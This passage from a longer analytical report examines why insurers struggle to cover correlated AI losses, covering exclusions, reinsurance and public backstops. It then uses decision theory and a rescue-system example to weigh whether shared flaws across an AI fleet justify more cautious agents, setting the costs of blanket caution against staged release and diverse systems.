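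CrowdStrike's program runs deep inside the operating system to detect attacks, and its customers' machines installed the update automatically. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. Airlines, hospitals and banks with little else in common stopped working on the same day. Each had its own policy, often from a different insurer, so one supplier's mistake could lead to claims across the whole market.

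Parametrix, a firm that models technology outages, estimated at the time that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost about $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. Insurers had limited their exposure in advance. Many cyber policies pay only once a system has been down for several hours, and large companies usually agree to bear the first part of any loss.

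The outage confirmed that thousands of policyholders can suffer losses from one cause, but insurers kept selling cyber cover. Correlation evidently doesn't make a risk uninsurable if the total loss stays small compared with insurers' capital.

### Exclusion, cover and silence

Many US insurers have moved to exclude AI-related losses from their ordinary business policies. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Most of the filings use templates from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording. ISO’s exclusion for generative AI took effect on 1 January 2026, and by July ISO was considering others for AI agents.

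The insurer W.R. Berkley went further, excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could therefore lose cover for a claim just because the person suing it alleged that AI was used.

An insurer that files an exclusion gains the right to use it but may never do so. AIG, for example, has said that it has no current plans to use its own. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND, examined insurers' filings. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the AI exclusions.

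RAND sorts insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them and those whose policies don't mention AI. The last group is the largest, though RAND had to infer this by elimination. A customer with a policy that doesn't mention AI may well have cover for an AI loss, but might have to go to court to find out. The same insurer can fall into different groups for different types of policy.

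Silent policies leave AI losses in the pool, so insurers carry a risk they have neither priced nor counted. Allen cites a July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist insurer, which attributes more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents to such policies. The broker Gallagher warns that reliance on a few model providers makes these hidden exposures more likely to be systemic.

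The number of exclusion filings therefore overstates how far insurers have withdrawn. Cueto also cites an August 2026 Reuters report that QBE, MSIG, Beazley and other insurers were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI and adding few exclusions. But a policy that doesn't mention AI isn't a sign that the insurer is confident, since an insurer that hasn't asked its customers how they use AI can't know whether their losses would be independent.

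### Reasons that would apply to a single policy

A hypothetical insurer that sells only one AI policy has no pool, so correlation between policyholders can't affect it. Any difficulty it still has must come from something other than correlation.

An insurer that pooled AI losses would face several difficulties. As Allen recounts, the Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for whether a risk is insurable. AI failed three outright, including the limit on the maximum possible loss and the requirement that insurer and customer have similar information. Of these two, only the maximum loss has much to do with correlation. However many policies an insurer sells, it can't easily see which model a customer uses or how carefully the customer's staff check the results.

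Insurance can become more expensive when the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy it. The Geneva Association's survey of businesses found some sign of this, since firms that use generative AI heavily, or have already had a serious incident with it, tend to be more interested in insurance.

The lone policy would also be hard to price because past losses vary so much. Allen compares the 812 Canadian dollars that an airline lost over its chatbot's false statement with the $1.5 billion that the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. And it might be unclear whether the customer, the model's developer or somebody else was legally responsible. This last problem could be easing, since a study of 559 US federal court opinions found that judges have mostly applied existing law to AI, according to Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*

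Insurers' wording suggests that these other reasons matter a great deal. If insurers were worried only about correlation, they could exclude just the losses caused by a fault in a widely used model. Berkley's exclusion also covers executives' public statements about AI and how a company trains its employees. In its filing, AIG called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and predicted that claims would probably increase, which is a worry about the average loss.

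Existing cases don't look much like one model failing thousands of customers at once. Of the 249 generative AI lawsuits that RAND examined, 150 were about intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Of 713 public incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. But a few years of records can't rule out a rare event. If a shared fault had a 1% chance of happening each year, there would be a 96% chance of seeing none in four years.

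Some in the industry do give correlation as a reason. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Chubb, one of the insurers that filed exclusions, warns in a guide for risk managers that AI losses may become more correlated because errors repeat across transactions and customers depend on the same suppliers.

Missing data can also create correlation. Suppose the insurer with 10,000 policies believes that 1% of customers will claim each year, but the true figure is 3%. It will lose an average of about $20,000 per policy, or $200 million in total, even if the claims are independent. Investors in mortgage pools also lost money because of a wrong estimate. An insurer can raise its prices when annual policies are renewed, so good data would eventually solve this problem, but it would not stop a faulty model from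 harming many customers at once.

Unclear law can also lead to many claims at once. RAND's list of ways AI claims could accumulate includes a "legal shock", in which a court ruling or enforcement action makes a common practice unlawful. If a court ruled against a widespread way of screening job applicants, thousands of employers might face claims in the same year, even if their programs were different and had made unrelated mistakes.

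### Different providers, the same weakness

An insurer can try to protect itself by spreading its policies across customers of different AI providers. Suppose the 10,000 customers are divided evenly among five providers, and each provider has its own 1% chance per year of a fault. If the faults are independent, two in one year are so unlikely that the insurer has to prepare for only one, which would affect a fifth of its customers. The capital it needs falls from $190,000 per policy to about $39,000. If one weakness causes all five faults, the insurer needs $190,000 per policy again.

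*The AI Resilience Challenge*, a November 2026 report by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, distinguishes two ways that losses can spread. Concentration means that many companies depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure. Correlation, in the report's narrower sense, means that separate systems fail in the same way because they have similar data, design or decision logic. For example, language models from competing companies often give the same wrong answer.

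The distinction matters to insurers because shared dependence on a provider is easier to detect than correlated errors. An insurer can ask customers which provider they use, and an outage is obvious. Correlated errors can occur while every system is running normally. For example, two banks might use credit models from different companies and both turn down the same kind of creditworthy applicant. Cueto notes that such a pattern might emerge only through complaints, regulatory action or lawsuits against organisations with no obvious connection.

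The report sorts AI risks into four zones:

- limited losses that insurers understand, which existing policies can in principle cover
- losses with an identifiable cause that can affect many companies at once
- errors that are hard to understand, or for which it is unclear who is liable
- systemic losses whose size and cause nobody can determine in advance.

A risk can move from one zone to another as companies adopt AI more widely or improve their controls. The report suggests watching for higher premiums, lower limits and new exclusions as early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable.

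The study is better evidence of what worries insurers than of how often AI systems fail together. The researchers interviewed 50 people between July and September 2026, 36 of them Zurich executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study didn't measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. An insurer also has a commercial interest in persuading customers to map their dependence on AI suppliers and prepare for failures, although the advice may still be sound.

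### What AI developers can insure

The companies that build the most widely used models have trouble buying enough insurance. Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company's insurance had also not covered all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, a fifth of that settlement.

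Companies have a legal incentive to list anything that might go wrong in a prospectus, so a prospectus is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence of what insurance a leading developer can buy. But a shortage of insurance doesn't prove that losses are correlated. The copyright settlement was a single very large claim against one company, and it would have strained that company's insurers even if no other AI company had ever lost a case.

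If a fault in a developer's model harms 10,000 customers and they all sue the developer, though, the claims can all fall under one insurance policy. Developers limit this risk by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and Allen says other developers offer similar terms. The main exception is intellectual property, for which several developers promise to cover customers' losses. Sellers notes that Anthropic's prospectus discloses some uncapped promises to customers.

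These contracts shift most other losses back to thousands of customers and their insurers. This spreads the losses over many more policies, but they still come from a single fault, so an insurer that covers many of those customers faces much the same total.

### Insurers that sell AI cover

Some insurers explicitly cover AI. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold AI insurance since 2018. It agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the model exceeds it. Armilla covers false outputs and poor performance up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026.

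Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, expect the market for AI insurance to grow. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that policies that don't mention AI already cover some AI liability, and that insurance written specifically for AI is starting small, as cyber insurance did before it became a $16.6 billion business in the US alone.

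Allen doubts that the comparison with cyber insurance is reassuring. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and he argues that a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software, whereas a defect in an AI model could affect everyone who uses it. The CrowdStrike outage weakens this contrast, since the same fault reached every customer that installed the update, and the cyber insurance market survived. But that fault was obvious, and CrowdStrike quickly withdrew the update. A model that gave subtly wrong medical advice might do harm for months before anybody noticed.

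The size of the new policies also makes them limited evidence that insurers can pool AI losses. A $25 million limit caps the insurer's loss from any one customer, but a single fault that triggered 1,000 such policies could still cost $25 billion. To limit that loss, the insurer would need to cap its total payment for any one fault. In the example with 10,000 policies and one shared model, a fault leads to $2 billion of claims. A $50 million cap would make the risk easy for the insurer to bear, but customers would recover only 2.5% of their losses.

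AXA XL's AI cover applies to companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not to those that use a service such as ChatGPT. According to Allen, this is because an insurer can inspect a model's training data and testing only if the customer controls the model. The restriction also avoids some of the most widely shared risks, because it excludes many of the customers most likely to make claims at the same time.

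Allen thinks that the US government could help a proper market develop sooner. He proposes

- a national database of AI incidents, so that insurers can estimate how often losses occur
- a working group of federal and state officials to review exclusions and make insurers state whether each type of policy covers AI
- public support for catastrophic losses, and
- licensed organisations that check companies' AI systems.

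Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, funded the paper. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that AI companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks once chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. Allen replies that the verifiers would need a public licence, and that a new Connecticut law and an Ohio bill forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check.

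Only the public support for catastrophic losses deals directly with correlation. The other proposals would mostly give insurers better information, which could make ordinary AI losses much easier to price. Verification would also make shared faults less likely if it caught flaws in widely used models. But if most verifiers used the same tests, they might all miss the same flaw.

### Reinsurance and public backstops

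Insurers already cover some losses that happen together. An earthquake can damage thousands of homes in one city at once, so a local insurer buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The reinsurer pools the risk of earthquakes in one region with the risk of storms and earthquakes elsewhere.

Suppose ten unrelated disasters each have a 1% chance per year of causing $10 billion of losses. Ten insurers, each covering one disaster, would need $10 billion apiece to meet the one-in-200 standard, or $100 billion in total. A reinsurer covering all ten could meet it with $10 billion, because two or more of the disasters would happen in the same year only about 0.4% of the time. Pooling reduces the capital needed even though the losses within each disaster are completely correlated, because the disasters are independent of one another.

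Allen writes that reinsurance doesn't work when one AI model can harm thousands of policyholders, because the pool is then effectively one large customer. This is true of a pool that contains only AI policies. But a reinsurer could cover the failure of a popular model as one of several kinds of disaster, provided it was no bigger than the others and unrelated to them.

Neither condition is safe to assume. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an AIUC estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion of direct damage, ten times the size of each disaster in the example. AIUC sells AI insurance, so it has an interest in the subject, and there is little data to check the figure against. A model failure could also lead to claims under cyber, crime and liability policies at once, which a reinsurer might have counted as separate risks. The losses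 could be worldwide, unlike those from an earthquake, because companies all over the world use the same few models.

Governments have stepped in before when correlated losses were too large for private insurers. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made it possible to insure US nuclear power plants. Britain created Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings drove reinsurers out of the market for terrorism cover in London, and the US passed its own terrorism insurance scheme in 2002. The Zurich and St. Gallen researchers think the largest AI losses might need a partnership between insurers and governments.

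A government can bear correlated AI losses more easily than an insurer, partly because it can borrow to cover them and recover the cost over decades, which lets the losses from rare disasters average out. An insurer must have the money when the claims arrive, so a rare disaster could bankrupt it in one bad year.

Under the nuclear scheme, each plant operator buys a fixed amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, and the government covers losses beyond that. AIUC's report sketches an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If the fund held $20 billion, a $100 billion catastrophe would leave the government with about $80 billion to pay. Insurers and developers would still lose enough to have a reason to prevent such a catastrophe. The report warns that the US terrorism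 scheme works more like a subsidy and may have encouraged carelessness.

Leung (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, recommends asking which obstacle to insurance each proposed scheme would remove, rather than only citing an existing scheme as a template. A public backstop would help cover a large correlated loss, but it would not show an insurer how its customers use AI or who is liable when something goes wrong.

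AI would also be harder to fit into such a scheme than nuclear power. The US has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, so it is rarely in doubt whether one has had an accident. Companies use AI models in a vast number of business processes, and it may be hard to prove that thousands of scattered losses came from the same defect. The law would have to define in advance what kind of failure counts, how large the combined losses must be and who decides. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to Merck's losses of about $1.4 billion from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

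## Whether correlated outcomes call for a more cautious agent

If deployments might share a flaw but the expected total is unchanged, a risk-neutral developer has no reason to abandon the risky policy. More cautious people had reason to accept the policy because a better total was nearly certain, and the possible shared flaw removes that near-certainty. Whether a developer should then refuse the policy depends on how cautious they are, and on how likely and how bad the shared failure would be.

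### How much caution it takes to refuse

The rescue system has a 20% chance of a flaw. It saves about 60 people per 100 cases if flawed and about 172.5 if sound, while the sure policy saves 100. A developer who must use one policy everywhere therefore risks 40 lives per 100 cases for the chance to save 72.5 more. The good result is four times as likely as the bad one, so refusing the gamble makes sense only if the loss seems more than four times as bad as the gain seems good.

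Expected utility theory represents caution with a concave function, which gives each additional life saved less weight than the one before. Zhao stresses that such a function only describes someone's preferences, so it doesn't imply that the hundredth person matters less than the first. A developer who uses the square root as this function scores the sure policy at 10, a total of 60 at 7.7 and a total of 172.5 at 13.1, so the loss is smaller than the gain even on this scale. The developer would choose the sure option in a single rescue but should still choose the risky policy for 100 rescues, despite the possible flaw.

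A much steeper function, such as −1/(x + 1)³ for a total of x lives, reverses the choice. With that function, the loss from saving 40 fewer people is about 4.4 times the gain from saving 72.5 more.

The philosopher Lara Buchak represents caution differently, by changing the weight of probabilities. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out her theory, called risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two outcomes, the formula is

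value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the chance of the better outcome, and the function r describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the agent is risk neutral. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%. With more than two outcomes, the calculation starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each further improvement, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well.

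An agent with r(p) = p² that counts every life equally values one attempt at Accident 2 at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives, so it prefers the sure rescue of one person. It values a hundred independent attempts at about 142 lives, so it strongly prefers the risky policy to 100 sure rescues. If one coin toss settled all 100 attempts, it would value them at only 75 lives and prefer the sure rescues. With the possible flaw, it values them at 60 + 0.64 × 112.5 = 132 lives, so this agent also accepts the risk.

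Buchak thinks an agent can reasonably give the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much weight as the better half, but that this is close to the limit. For such an agent, r(0.5) = 1/6. If r is a power of p, the agent still values the possibly flawed system at about 123 lives.

The table compares these attitudes. For a large fleet, the last column gives the chance of a flaw above which the sure policy is better.

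| Attitude | One rescue | 100 independent rescues | 100 rescues on one toss | 100 rescues with a 20% chance of a flaw | Switches to the sure policy above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | Risky | Risky | Risky | Risky | 64% |
| Square root of the total | Sure | Risky | Sure | Risky | 58% |
| Buchak, r(p) = p² | Sure | Risky | Sure | Risky | 40% |
| Buchak, near her limit | Sure | Risky | Sure | Risky | 33% |
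| −1/(x + 1)³ | Sure | Risky | Sure | Sure | 18% |

A moderately cautious developer therefore has no reason to refuse the risky policy in this example, because it is so much better on average. Correlation matters far more when the advantage is small. In Thoma's 34% version of the rescue case, the risky policy saves only 102 people per 100 cases on average. An agent with r(p) = p² would accept it if there were more than about 1,600 independent cases. But if there is a 20% chance of a flaw that lowers the success rate to 20%, and the overall success rate still averages 34%, the risky policy is worth only about 94 lives per 100 cases to this agent, even over a million cases.

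Real developers also won't know that the chance of a flaw is 20%. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a type of risk aversion, called ambiguity aversion, in which people dislike variation mainly when they are unsure of the probabilities. Someone who knew only that the chance of a flaw was between 10% and 45% might reject the risky policy for that reason, even though most of the attitudes in the table favour it at 20%.

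### Taking the risk in only some cases

Thoma assumes that the developer must make the same choice in every case. Without that assumption, the developer can send teams to Accident 2 in a fraction f of the 100 cases and to Accident 1 in the rest. The expected totals are then

saved if the system is flawed = 100 − 40f

saved if it is sound = 100 + 72.5f

| Risky cases out of 100 | Saved if flawed | Saved if sound | Average |
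|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 90 | 118 | 112.5 |
| 45 | 82 | 133 | 122.5 |
| 67 | 73 | 149 | 133.5 |
| 100 | 60 | 172.5 | 150 |

The very cautious developer who refused the risky policy would now take the risk in about 45 cases. The first few gambles are easy to accept because they can't reduce the total by much. Any developer with a smooth concave function will want to take at least some of them if each is small compared with the total. Having to treat all cases alike would lead the very cautious developer to lose more than 22 additional lives per 100 on average.

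Buchak's theory gives no such reason to split the cases if every life counts equally. With r(p) = p², each case moved to the risky option adds 0.32 to the value of the policy, whether it is the first or the last, so the developer should move them all. With a less favourable gamble, each case moved would subtract a fixed amount, so the developer should move none.

One objection to splitting the cases is that it is unfair. If two people were trapped in identical accidents in neighbouring valleys, the system could send a team to one and not the other, with no difference between them to justify it. The developer could answer that a lottery decides which cases get a team, so people in the same position start with the same chance of getting one. Thoma notes that giving people equal chances of harm seems fairer than picking who will suffer it, although expected utility theory treats the two as equally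 good when their outcomes are equally good.

A lottery could even be fairer than a uniform policy in the rescue case. Always choosing Accident 1 gives the one person there a 100% chance of rescue and the three people at Accident 2 no chance. In her seminar talk, Thoma rules out randomising because it could give all four people the same one-in-three chance. To do that, the system would choose Accident 2 two-thirds of the time. Over 100 cases, this would save about 133 people on average, and about 73 if the system is flawed. The most equal lottery is therefore riskier than the split the very cautious developer would choose, which gives the person at Accident 1 a 55% chance of rescue and each person at Accident 2 a 22.5% chance.

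### Whose total counts

Suppose 100 developers each use a rescue system in 100 cases, and each system has an independent 20% chance of a flaw. The risky policy saves about 15,000 people, compared with 10,000 under the sure policy. The risky policy does worse only if at least 65 of the systems are flawed, which is practically impossible, so the aggregation argument works almost perfectly for society as a whole.

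But about 20 of the developers will save fewer people than they could have saved for certain, and the lawsuits might bankrupt them. A developer who fears this has a reason to choose the sure policy, and if they all do, about 5,000 more people will die. Society would want the developers to be less cautious than is in their own interest, so it might arrange for them to share the cost of failures, as insurers do for house fires.

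The opposite can happen if all 100 developers build on the same underlying model, so that a flaw affects all of the systems or none. Each developer still has a 20% chance of saving about 60 people and an 80% chance of saving about 172.5, so it could not detect the change from its own results. But society now has a 20% chance of saving 4,000 fewer people than it could have saved for certain. The hedge funds of August 2007 were in a similar position, since each could measure its own risks but not how many other funds held the same shares. Only someone with information from across the companies, such as a regulator, could decide how much caution this calls for.

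The caution can disappear if the developer defines the total even more broadly. Suppose other rescue services save 1,000 people for certain, and the very cautious developer, who uses the function −1/(x + 1)³, includes them in the total. The choice is then between 1,100 saved for certain and a gamble between 1,060 and 1,172.5. The loss is now about 0.7 times as bad as the gain is good, so the developer should take the risk in all 100 cases.

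Under theories that are sensitive to catastrophes, what happens to people whom a policy doesn't affect can still change whether that policy is the best one. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, a survey of research on low-probability disasters, note that many scholars object to this feature. It seems odd, for example, that successful rescues elsewhere should affect which accident a team attends.

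Buchak's formula avoids part of this problem, because adding 1,000 certain rescues raises the value of both policies equally. Uncertain rescues elsewhere still affect the comparison. If their number varied independently with a standard deviation of 500, an agent with r(p) = p² would mark down the risky policy by only about one life for its extra risk. Without that background uncertainty, the reduction is 18, from an average of 150 to a value of 132. A government that considers all the risks its citizens face may therefore have reason to be nearly risk neutral about any one AI fleet, unless the fleet is large enough to account for most of the total risk. That condition is closely related to Zhao's exception for a single decision whose stakes far outweigh those of all the others.

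Correlation has no effect if what counts is each person's own prospects. A victim at Accident 2 has a 50% chance of rescue whether or not other attempts share a flaw. If every victim has the risk function r(p) = p², that chance is worth 0.25 to each of them, or 0.75 to the three together, which is less than the value of rescuing one person for certain. Adding up individual values this way favours the sure policy however many cases there are, so on this approach the aggregation argument fails even when the cases are independent.

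Mogensen shows that this approach has a troubling result: it can favour an option that is certain to produce less total welfare. Suppose two people can either have a welfare of 5 each or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. The toss guarantees a total of 11 instead of 10. But with r(p) = p², each person values the toss at only 2.75, so adding up their values favours the option of 5 each. Anyone who judges policies only by total welfare must reject that result. Buchak thinks that people who choose for others should respect those others' attitudes to risk and, if the attitudes are unknown, use the most cautious reasonable attitude.

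Which total matters may also depend on the AI agent's purpose. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between agents that represent a particular user, which should copy that user's attitude to risk, and off-the-shelf tools, whose risk attitudes the developer should set or tightly limit. The developer of a tool would naturally be concerned about correlation between customers. But an agent that represents one user would no longer be acting only for that user if it gave up an option that was good for them just because other users might lose at the same time.

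### Whether deaths are worse when they happen together

Rheinberger and Treich cite an example by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of the four available planes is defective. If each takes a different plane, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, they have a 75% chance of all surviving and a 25% chance of all dying. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but Schelling thought the family should fly together, because then nobody is likely to be left grieving. The US president and vice president, however, travel separately because the country would suffer more from losing both at once.

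Catastrophe aversion is a preference for less variation in the number of deaths when the expected number is the same. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney showed that it conflicts with a preference for sharing risk equally. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, there will be exactly one death. Giving each an independent 50% chance of dying is more equal, but it creates a 25% chance that both die.

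Keeney's result assumes that individual risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) extends it to correlated risks, where the conflict is no longer inevitable.

| Arrangement | Each person's chance of dying | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|
| A named person dies | 100% and 0% | 0% |
| Separate coin tosses | 50% and 50% | 25% |
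| One toss decides which person dies | 50% and 50% | 0% |
| One toss decides whether both die | 50% and 50% | 50% |

The last three arrangements are equally fair in the sense that each person faces the same risk, and only the correlation differs. Bernard and colleagues prove that for two people with fixed individual risks, a higher correlation always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic. Similarly, moving a whole fleet from varied software to one shared program may leave each person's risk unchanged while making it more likely that many die together.

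With more than two people, the correlations between pairs do not alone determine which distribution is more catastrophic. This is consistent with the rescue examples, where shared causes that produced the same correlation led to very different chances of a bad total.

A strong public preference for avoiding large accidents would give regulators a reason to discourage such sharing even if it didn't increase the expected number of deaths, but most surveys suggest there is no such preference. Of the 19 results on life-and-death choices that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 point towards accepting catastrophes, three towards avoiding them and three are mixed. In one study of 222 people, 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground would be worse in a single accident, while 67% thought they would be worse in separate ones.

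An early exception was *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), by Hammerton and colleagues. They asked whether society should accept the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 or expose all 100 to an independent one-in-100 chance of death. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death, the option that rules out two or more deaths. But when other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

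The answers also depend on wording. In a question about a disease that threatens 600 people, 72% chose the safer programme when the question described lives saved, and 78% chose the gamble when it described deaths. The surveys use hypothetical choices, most with fewer than 1,000 possible deaths, so they are weak evidence of attitudes to a disaster that kills millions.

There is another reason to be careful about applying them to AI. In one study, people said that the authorities should be held responsible for many small accidents, whereas a rare large one was more like bad luck. A flaw that a developer installed in every car or rescue centre would hardly look like bad luck, so people might judge it more harshly. On the other hand, the victims could be strangers to one another in many cities, so their deaths wouldn't destroy a family or a community as a single local disaster can.

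Regulators are divided on whether to be stricter about large accidents. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed monetary value, so it treats 100 deaths together the same as 100 separate ones. Several European countries also limit how often accidents above a certain size may happen. How strict such a limit is depends on an exponent. If the exponent is 1, accidents that kill at least 100 people must be 100 times rarer than those that kill at least one, and if it is 2, they must be 10,000 times rarer. Rheinberger and Treich object that these limits lack a good theoretical basis.

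The case for extra caution about deaths that happen at the same time is therefore weak if it rests on public opinion or the deaths themselves. It is stronger when a large loss causes further damage, for example by overwhelming hospitals or leaving a country without a government.

### What other precautions would cost

A developer worried about a shared flaw could make the agent choose the safe option in every case, but other ways of reducing the risk sacrifice less. The table compares several of them for the rescue system, using averages per 100 cases.

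| Precaution | Average saved | Saved if the system is flawed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always risky) | 150 | 60 | None |
| Always sure | 100 | 100 | 50 lives on average |
| Risky in at most 45 cases | 122.5 | 82 | 27.5 lives on average, and like cases treated differently |
| Two independent systems | 150 | 116 if one is flawed, 60 if both are | Building and maintaining a second system |
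| Trial in ten cases, then decide | 154 | 84 | The other 90 cases must wait for the results |
| Perfect test before release | 158 | 100 | The test itself, and any delay |

Always choosing the safe option loses the most lives because the agent gives up the advantage of the risky option even though the system is probably sound. This caution also doesn't target correlated failures. An agent that considers only the spread of outcomes in its own case faces the same 50% chance whether the attempts are independent or share a flaw, so it would be just as cautious in a fleet whose failures average out perfectly. The developer should worry about uncertainty in the success rate that all the cases share, especially if that rate could fall below one-third, the point at which the risky option stops being worthwhile.

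Caution in individual cases can even make a whole fleet more dangerous, as it did when Waymo's cars stopped to request help during the San Francisco blackout.

Using two systems, each in half of the cases, keeps the average at 150. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 4%, so in a large fleet the chance of doing worse than the sure policy falls from 20% to 4%. Even the very cautious developer would then take the risk in every case. However, independent flaws are hard to achieve because separately developed models often make the same mistakes. If a flaw in one system meant a 50% chance of a flaw in the other, both would be flawed 10% of the time. The very cautious developer would still accept this risk, which is half the original.

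If the second system is worse, dividing the work between the two lowers the average number of people saved. If it saves only 140 people per 100 cases on average, an equal split saves five fewer people per 100 cases than using the better system alone. A developer whose best single model outperforms every combination, as in the contest-programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, would have to decide how much average performance to give up for protection against a flaw in that model.

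The trial in the table is a simple form of staged release. The developer takes the risky option in the first ten cases and switches to the sure one if two or fewer succeed. This detects a flawed system about 68% of the time and wrongly rejects a sound one about 2% of the time. The average rises above 150 because the developer stops using the risky option when it is probably the worse one. A risk-neutral developer therefore has a reason to run the trial too, if the remaining cases can wait.

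Testing before release could do better still, but it may delay the benefits. A developer that uses the sure option during a perfect test saves, on average, 0.58 fewer lives per case than one that already knows the result. If the test takes up more than about 14 of the 100 cases, a risk-neutral developer would do better to release the system untested. A more cautious developer would accept a longer delay, because the test also removes the chance of saving only 60 people.

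Trials and tests can still miss flaws that appear only in unusual conditions, such as a major storm. Limiting how many cases depend on one system reduces the loss even from a flaw nobody anticipated. In the example, the limit loses 27.5 lives per 100 only because the remaining cases go to the sure option. If a second good system handles them instead, the limit loses little more than variety does.

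Such a limit could also become stricter as a fleet grows. Under the kind of rule that some European regulators use for accidents, with an exponent of 2, a developer that doubled the number of people a single flaw could kill would have to make such a flaw a quarter as likely. If it couldn't show this, it would have to run part of the fleet on a different system. Agents could still take the option with the higher expected value in each case, while the limit controlled how much could go wrong at once.
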